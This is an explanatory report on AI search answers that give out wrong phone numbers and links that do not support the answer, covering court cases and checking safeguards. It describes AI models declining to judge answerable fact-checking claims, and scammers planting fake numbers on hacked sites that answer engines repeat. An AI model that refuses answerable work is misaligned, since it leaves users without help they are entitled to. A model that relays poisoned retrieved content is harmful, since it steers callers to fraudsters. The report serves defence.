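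The court thought that Google could reasonably compare an overview with its sources, at least after somebody complains. This reasoning would help someone whose number an overview gave out only if the linked page didn't support the answer. If the model invented the number, Google could see within seconds that the digits aren't on the page. But the clinic's old number was copied from an old directory, so Google would find that the overview matched its source even though the number was wrong.

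Another obstacle is that the publishers sued because the overview damaged their reputation, and wrongly giving 555-0163 as a pharmacy's number doesn't insult the person who has that number. A private person might argue that a stream of misdirected calls violates their personality rights in some other way, but the Munich court didn't decide that question.

Four days after the Munich decision, Berlin's regional court ruled for Google in a case brought by a perfume maker, which had sued because AI Overviews used its brand names to recommend cheap imitations. The court considered the overview a search format that reflected the ordinary results, with a link to a matching result behind each statement, and noted that Google doesn't sell perfume. SKW Schwarz discusses the two decisions together. Forrester (2026) writes in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* that two German courts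 now treat AI answers as the platform's own speech, which would be an overstatement if the second court is Berlin's.

The two decisions are compatible because the trademark case depended on whether Google used the brand names in its own advertising, while the Munich case depended on whether it had made a false statement. But in both, it mattered whether the linked pages contained what the overview contained. If other courts follow this approach, a link that doesn't support its sentence would count against the company. Neither ruling is from a higher court, and the Munich one is only a preliminary injunction.

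### The Wolf River case

In the best-known American case, the links also reportedly didn't support the answer. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company with about 200 employees, sued Google in March 2025. According to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, the company objected to a statement that the state's attorney general was suing it over deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had sued several other solar companies.

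PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that one of the documents Google linked to didn't mention Wolf River. The complaint alleges that the system had merged other companies' legal troubles with Wolf River's business. Google's search box also led people towards the false answer by suggesting "Wolf River Electric lawsuit" when they typed the company's name, much as it had in the Munich publisher's case by suggesting the German word for "scam" beside the publisher's name.

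Wolf River claims that customers ended their contracts after reading the overview. Its founder, Justin Nielsen, told The New York Times that once customers see such a warning, "it's damn near impossible to win them back." These are one side's allegations. Google had the case moved to federal court in the summer of 2025. Haynes Boone also describes a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over a chatbot's false claim that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol. That case settled after four months, so it set no precedent.

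American law generally protects websites from liability for material that other people provide. It is much less clear that this protection covers sentences that a company's own model writes, particularly sentences that appear in none of the sources. Even a clear win for Wolf River would do little for someone in Fernando's position. Wolf River can point to lost contracts and a false statement about itself, but few lawyers would take a case in which the only harm was eight calls.

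### Disclaimers

Google warns on its help page that AI Overviews can make mistakes, and most chatbots carry a similar notice. Such warnings have helped the chatbot's maker in at least one American case. In May 2025 a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI against a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. The court's reasons included that ChatGPT had warned the journalist using it about errors and that he hadn't believed the claim.

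The Munich court took a different view, partly because the overviews it examined contained no hint that they might be unreliable, a point Oxford Law Blogs highlights. Google could add a prominent warning to each overview, and a future court might then be more sympathetic. But the rest of the answer would still sound certain, and the court's remark about usefulness would still apply. Google can't easily promote overviews as saving people from opening links and then argue that people should have opened them.

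Some people worry that liability would make AI answers impossible to offer. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) warns that the German ruling could be "devastating" for AI Overviews if it stands. The essay multiplies five trillion searches a year by an error rate of 10% to get 16,000 erroneous summaries every second, which assumes every search produces an overview. If only 42% do, as Agarwal and Sen observed, the figure falls to about 6,700, and at Xu and colleagues' 13.7% it falls to about 2,200. Most of these errors harm nobody and would never reach a court, but a tiny fraction of 2,200 a second would still mean many complaints.

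The number is a reason to limit liability, perhaps to errors that a company fails to fix after a complaint, as the Munich court was willing to consider. It is a weaker reason to remove liability altogether. Google told the court that liability would make AI in search impossible, but the court found that Google had offered nothing to support this claim.

A disclaimer may affect a company's dispute with its users, but it has little bearing on people like Fernando. A user who reads the warning can decide whether to risk calling. If the number belongs to someone else, the harm falls mostly on that person, who never saw the warning and had no say in the decision.

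## What can prevent a wrong number or an empty link

Few readers open the links, and people who receive misdirected calls never see them, so most checking has to happen before an answer appears. Developers of answer engines can do this in several ways. The simplest is to compare the digits in the answer with those in the cited source. A programmer could write this check in an afternoon, and it also gives the strongest guarantee.

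### Comparing the digits

Ordinary software can check whether a string of digits appears on a page, without a language model's judgment. An engine needs this check even when it has retrieved the right page, because a model can still misstate what the page says. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites an October 2026 leaderboard that tests how faithfully models summarise a supplied document. The latest models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had hallucination rates ranging from 6.5% to 19.2%.

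The software runs after the model has drafted an answer and before the reader sees it:

1. Find every phone number in the draft.
2. Rewrite each one in a standard form. Remove spaces, hyphens, dots and brackets, turn unusual characters into ordinary digits, and add any missing country or area code.
3. Find every phone number on the retrieved pages and rewrite it in the same form. Use the whole page, including the header, the footer, the menus and the code behind "tap to call" buttons.
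4. If the linked page has the number, show the answer.
5. If only another retrieved page has it, move the link to that page.
6. If no retrieved page has it, withhold the number and link to the organisation's website instead.

Without the standard form, the software would reject many good numbers. *Beyond Top-K* (2026), a paper on searching long documents, reports that one document contained 14,269 numbers with digit grouping, such as commas between thousands. A model searching for one of these numbers typically omits the commas and finds nothing. According to Globes, scammers also write planted numbers with emojis and special characters, which answer engines still read as digits.

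The software should also compare only complete numbers. If it deletes every space on a page and then looks for seven digits in a row, it may find them in the middle of an invoice number.

Suppose retrieval has found four pages for the Quillmere Clinic. The contact page has 555-0142 in its footer, the old directory has 555-0187, the news story has no number, and the unrelated Quillmere Dental Clinic's page has 555-0119. The steps then give these results:

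| Number in the draft | Link in the draft | Page that has the number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 555-0142 | Contact page | Contact page | Shown |
| 555-0142 | News story | Contact page | Shown, with the link moved |
| 555-0124, two digits swapped | Contact page | None | Withheld |
| 555-0163, invented | Contact page | None | Withheld |
| 555-0187, out of date | Old directory | Old directory | Shown, though wrong |
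| 555-0119, the dentist's | Dentist's page | Dentist's page | Shown, though wrong |

An invented number will almost never pass the software's check. If the retrieved pages contain 50 phone numbers, a random eight-digit number will match one of them about once in two million attempts. But the check confirms only that the digits are on the page, which can be weak evidence that the number is right, as the last two rows show.

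Moving the link can make things worse. If the model gives 555-0187 from its training data and links to the clinic's contact page, a reader who clicks will notice the conflict, unless the software has moved the link to the old directory, which also lists 555-0187. When the retrieved pages disagree, the engine should therefore give priority to the clinic's own page, or at least show both numbers.

The software will also withhold some correct numbers, such as one that appears on the page only in an image. Finding phone numbers in text isn't perfectly reliable either. *An Agentic Workflow for Detecting Personally Identifiable Information in Crash Narratives* (2026) tested Presidio, an open-source tool, on written accounts of road crashes. Presidio found 94% of the phone numbers, and 88% of the strings it labelled as phone numbers really were. Contact pages should be easier to search than crash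 reports. A cautious developer could still treat any long string of digits in the draft as a phone number, because any number the software misses in the draft will reach the reader unchecked.

Hobbs and Hinson's fact-checking system has a rule that compares the numbers in a claim with those in its source. In their test, it wrongly rejected 107 supported claims and caught only 29 unsupported ones. Because the test had far more supported claims, both figures are just under 0.5% of their kind, so the rule was about as useful as rejecting claims at random. The likely reason is that ordinary prose can change a figure and stay faithful to it, for example by rounding 48.7% to "nearly half". People don't round phone numbers, so the result is a reason to restrict the comparison to phone numbers and similar strings rather than drop it.

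Exact matching is already used to check quotations. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) describes a system that requires each quotation to appear word for word in the passage it cites, ignoring differences in spacing and quotation marks. The system discards quotations that fail and changes its verdict to "Cannot determine" if none are left.

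### Deciding which pages count

The old directory passes the digit comparison because the software treats all pages alike. A source rule also requires the number to come from the organisation's own website, or from a directory that has verified it with the organisation. Google's *Fighting Scams on Search* (2025) similarly tells searchers that a customer service number has only one official source, and that some businesses don't have a customer service number.

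The rule would have led AI Mode to Swiggy's own statement that it had no customer care line. It would also block numbers that fraudsters plant on forums and complaint sites, no matter how many copies they post.

The rule has to depend on whose page it is rather than how respectable it looks, so a museum's website should not count as a source for an airline's phone number. Couch-Friedman reports that scammers now hack the websites of universities, charities, museums and government bodies, and add PDF files full of false customer service numbers that the sites' administrators don't see. An engine that trusts government websites in general will accept false numbers from these hacked sites.

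That means the engine needs a record of which website belongs to which organisation, and scammers register lookalike web addresses to exploit mistakes. The rule also fails if the organisation's own site has an old leaflet or someone hacks it. Directories can also mislead: Williams found images with false numbers on Google Maps listings.

An incomplete directory can do more harm than none. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) had language models decide whether a cited document was still in force, using a publisher's record of replacements. With a correct record, the models did nearly as well as a simple lookup. When the researchers deleted entries, the models caught markedly fewer outdated documents than they had from the texts alone, apparently because they took a missing entry to mean that the document had not been replaced. Labelling the record as incomplete restored most of the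 lost detections in three of the four models, but it also brought back their earlier false alarms.

The same could happen with the clinic. A model that sees 555-0187 in a trusted directory, with no note of a change, may ignore a notice on the clinic's own page saying that the clinic has moved. In *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose an audit in which missing evidence about a source leaves the question open and never counts as reassurance. They have tested it only on artificial records, but the principle seems right for directories too.

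A rule that accepts phone numbers only from an organisation's own website discards many good numbers. Most citations in Seer Interactive's count led to other organisations' pages, and many of the numbers on such pages work. Some village clinics have no website, so the rule would exclude their numbers entirely.

### Links tied to a quotation

Anthropic's *Citations* describes a feature for developers building on its Claude models. Software first splits each document into sentences. As the model writes its answer, it uses a fixed internal format to mark which sentences support each part. Software then turns each mark into a document number and a position, such as characters 20 to 36, and copies the text at that position into the citation.

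The model therefore chooses the passage but doesn't write the quotation. Anthropic states that the feature won't cite a document or location that the developer didn't supply. This rules out invented quotations and, as long as the developer supplied a real page, invented web addresses.

The citation feature doesn't rule out a wrong number. The model still writes the answer token by token, so it can write 555-0124 beside the genuine quotation "Call us on 555-0142." It can also cite a real sentence that doesn't support the number, such as one about the waiting room. The feature doesn't guarantee that every statement has a citation, either. Anthropic tells developers who extract several values from a document to confirm that each value has at least one citation, and warns that a request for only structured data may produce few or none. The feature can't cite scanned PDFs that lack readable text.

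Anthropic also reports that the feature found relevant quotations more reliably than instructions alone. The company was testing its own product, but the result is plausible.

The larger benefit is probably to readers. If an app displays the quotation under the answer, anyone can compare the two numbers without opening a page, which matters because few people open one. A developer could also have software require that the digits in the answer appear in the quotation. It would be better still for the software to copy the digits from the quotation and never display the ones the model wrote. That would make miscopying impossible, though the quotation could still come from the old directory.

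### A second model as judge

Many developers use a language model to read the page and judge whether it supports the sentence. This can catch errors that software can't detect by comparing digits, such as giving 555-0119 when that number belongs to a dentist.

Hobbs and Hinson tested such judges on 1,088 claims from Liu and colleagues' work on answer engines. Their own system, GauntletScore, combines the readings of three models. They also scored two of the three separately:

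| Judge | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught |
|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 86% | 69% |
| Model A alone | 92% | 55% |
| Model B alone | 91% | 58% |

Even the combined system let through about three in ten unsupported claims. Hobbs and Hinson sell GauntletScore, so they had no reason to understate its performance. On a wider set of claims, when models A and B both reached the same verdict with high confidence, it was right 98.7% of the time, but this happened for only one claim in five.

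Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, found the opposite weakness. They planted errors in a long report with links to web pages and had eight models judge it. The models rejected between 86% and nearly 100% of the altered claims, depending on the type of error, but also 18% to 47% of the claims that the pages supported. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, and the pages supported fewer than one in five claims in this test, so the rates shouldn't carry over directly to an ordinary answer. The most expensive model cost 49 times as much as the cheapest and wasn't reliably better.

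The most relevant test of whether models notice a link to the wrong page comes from law. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, altered real legal citations and asked 14 model configurations whether the cited text supported the sentence. They caught 93% to 100% of the errors when the citation pointed to an unrelated case, but 37% to 61% in court opinions when only the page number was wrong. The models tended to accept a page because it was about the right topic. Telling them to verify support on the cited page raised the share they caught by 10 to 28 percentage points, but it also made them reject more valid citations.

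The news story about the clinic's waiting room is this kind of error, because it is about the right organisation but doesn't contain the right fact. A judge will probably do better with a phone number than with a point of law, because there is less to interpret. But software can compare digits exactly, so there is no reason to use a fallible model for that. The judge is more useful for checking things software can't, such as whose number it is, whether it's for patients or suppliers, and whether the page announces that the clinic has closed.

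### Declining to give a number

A developer can also train or instruct the model to abstain when it can't confirm a number. Ordinary grading, which rewards guessing, discourages this.

Abstention helps most with invented numbers. A model can draft the answer twice and decline to answer if the two numbers differ, as in the safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tested. This won't catch a memorised number that comes out the same each time, or a planted number that the model copies from a page on both attempts. It would probably also have failed to prevent many of the calls to Fernando, the Spanish engineer, if the model gave his number whenever it had no better one.

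Models can also abstain too much. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) gave ten models identical evidence on 293 claims. All ten declined to judge some claims that had a definite answer in the reference data. Two Qwen models with 27 billion and 122 billion parameters did this on 37 and 28 claims, so greater size didn't eliminate the problem. The researchers also tried a validation rule that turned doubtful verdicts into abstentions. It did more harm than good for seven of the ten models, and the worst-affected model lost 15 correct verdicts. Some of the models' own abstentions may have been reasonable, because the researchers didn't check whether the evidence was enough to decide each claim.

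When the engine can't confirm a clinic's phone number, saying so and linking to the clinic's contact page is more useful than replying only "I can't help with that." The caller can then reach the contact page with one click.

### Fixed lists for helplines

For crisis lines, the best option is probably to have software insert the helpline entry from a list instead of having a language model write the number. A person maintains the list, which is organized by country.

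Ash, one of six apps that Knysh and Pohrebniak assessed, does something close to this by sending users to Find a Helpline, an outside database. Once the user picks a country, it offers at least three services and shows which are open at that moment, which no other app in the assessment did. Youper gave its users broken links. Ash's approach fails if the outside site is down, though. None of the six apps made crisis resources available offline, although a list of phone numbers takes up almost no space on a phone. The assessment didn't check whether the numbers were accurate, so it is evidence that a directory is easier to use, but not that its entries are right.

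Somebody has to keep the list current, but this takes little time for helplines. If a company lists 500 lines and spends five minutes a month confirming each one, the work takes about 42 hours a month. Doing the same for a million clinics and shops would take about 83,000 hours a month, so ordinary businesses need a different solution. A list also helps only if the model recognises that the person needs it and the software identifies the right country.

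### What each measure stops

| Measure | Invented number | Memorised number for the wrong organisation | Outdated number | Planted number | Unsupporting link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing digits | Stops | Stops, unless a retrieved page has it | Misses | Misses | Stops most |
| Source rule alone | Misses | Misses | Stops most | Stops most | Misses |
| Link tied to a quotation | Exposes, if the app shows the quotation | Exposes, if the app shows the quotation | Misses | Misses | Exposes |
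| Second model as judge | Catches many | Catches many | Misses most | Misses most | Catches many |
| Abstention | Stops some | Stops few | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Fixed list, for helplines | Stops | Stops | Stops, if someone maintains it | Stops | Stops |

The source rule only limits which pages the engine may use, so by itself it doesn't stop the model from inventing a number. The source rule and the digit comparison together cover nearly everything in the table. The main gaps are errors on the organisation's own site and numbers for the wrong department.

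### A thousand queries

All these measures withhold some right numbers. To see how many, suppose 1,000 people ask for the numbers of small organisations, and every draft answer contains a number. These figures are invented for illustration:

| Where software finds the number | Right numbers | Wrong numbers |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation's own site or a verified directory | 600 | 10 |
| Only on other retrieved pages | 200 | 80 |
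| On no retrieved page | 50 | 60 |

For the second model, assume GauntletScore's rates, so that it rejects 69% of the numbers that are on no page and 14% of the others. The options then compare like this:

| Measure | Wrong numbers shown | Right numbers withheld | Share of shown numbers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | 0 | 15% |
| Second model as judge | 96 | 148 | 12% |
| Comparing digits | 90 | 50 | 10% |
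| Comparing digits, plus the source rule | 10 | 250 | 2% |

On these assumptions, comparing digits works better than using the second model on both counts. The assumptions may slightly understate the model's accuracy, because it might do better on phone numbers than on ordinary sentences.

Whether to add the source rule is a harder choice. The rule stops another 80 wrong numbers but withholds another 200 right ones, or 2.5 for each wrong number stopped. It is worth adding if giving a wrong number does more than 2.5 times as much harm as withholding a right one, which is probably true for most organisations. Someone who gets a link instead of a number loses perhaps a minute, while someone who gets a wrong number can end up calling a fraudster or disturbing a stranger.

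When a number fails, the engine can also search the organisation's own site again, this time specifically for a phone number. With the source rule in place, 390 of the 1,000 drafts fail (250 right and 140 wrong). If the second search found the current number for 60% of them and made no new mistakes, the engine would show 834 right numbers and 10 wrong ones. With no checks, it would show 850 and 150. So most of the apparent trade-off may come from stopping after the first failure. The 60% is a guess, and the rate would be lower for organisations with poor websites or none.

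### What the companies have deployed

Google has published the most about its protections. *Fighting Scams on Search* reports that Google's AI-powered systems now catch 20 times as many scam pages as before. When Google noticed more scams aimed at people looking for airline customer service, it added specific protections, and such attacks fell by more than 80%. *How we’re using AI to combat the latest scams* repeats the airline figure.

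That would be a large improvement, but Google doesn't explain how it counted attacks, and the figure covers Search in general, not AI Overviews specifically. An 80% fall would still leave one attack in five. In October 2026, well over a year after Google's report, Couch-Friedman wrote that AI Overviews and AI Mode were presenting scam call centres as the official lines of major travel companies. Both accounts can be true, since scammers moved on to hacked websites, but it is hard to call a protection effective when the same kind of scam still reaches the answers.

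Madhyamam Online, an Indian news site, reports that Google has since added safeguards to improve scam detection in AI Overviews. No measurement of their effect seems to be public.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a comparable figure for ChatGPT. It advises developers to tell the model to cite only supporting sources, but that instruction doesn't guarantee the model will do so. Anthropic's quotation feature does guarantee where a link points, but only in products whose developers turn it on.

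None of the three seems to have announced that it compares the digits of a phone number with those on the linked page. They may do this without announcing it, and Seer's finding that 93% of numbers were on the linked page is compatible with that. To test whether the protections work, an outside group could ask each engine for the same 1,000 numbers every month and publish the results.

### What a caller can do

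The safest habit is to take the number from the organisation's own page. Tom's Guide's *I almost got scammed by AI Overviews* recommends ignoring all contact details in AI Overviews for customer service, banking and technical support. The AI answer can still help the caller find the website, as long as they check the web address closely. For a bank, the number on the back of the card is better than any number found by searching.

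Tom's Guide also suggests searching for the number before calling, and Google advises comparing several searches. A search takes about 30 seconds and may turn up a scam warning. Finding no warning means much less, because a number can be wrong without anyone having complained about it online. Odd symbols or emojis among the digits are a bad sign, because a real company has no reason to disguise its phone number.

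If the organisation's site gives no number, there may not be one. A planted number is most tempting then, when someone is frustrated by a missing order or a long chat queue. Anyone who has given card details to a fake number should call their bank straight away.
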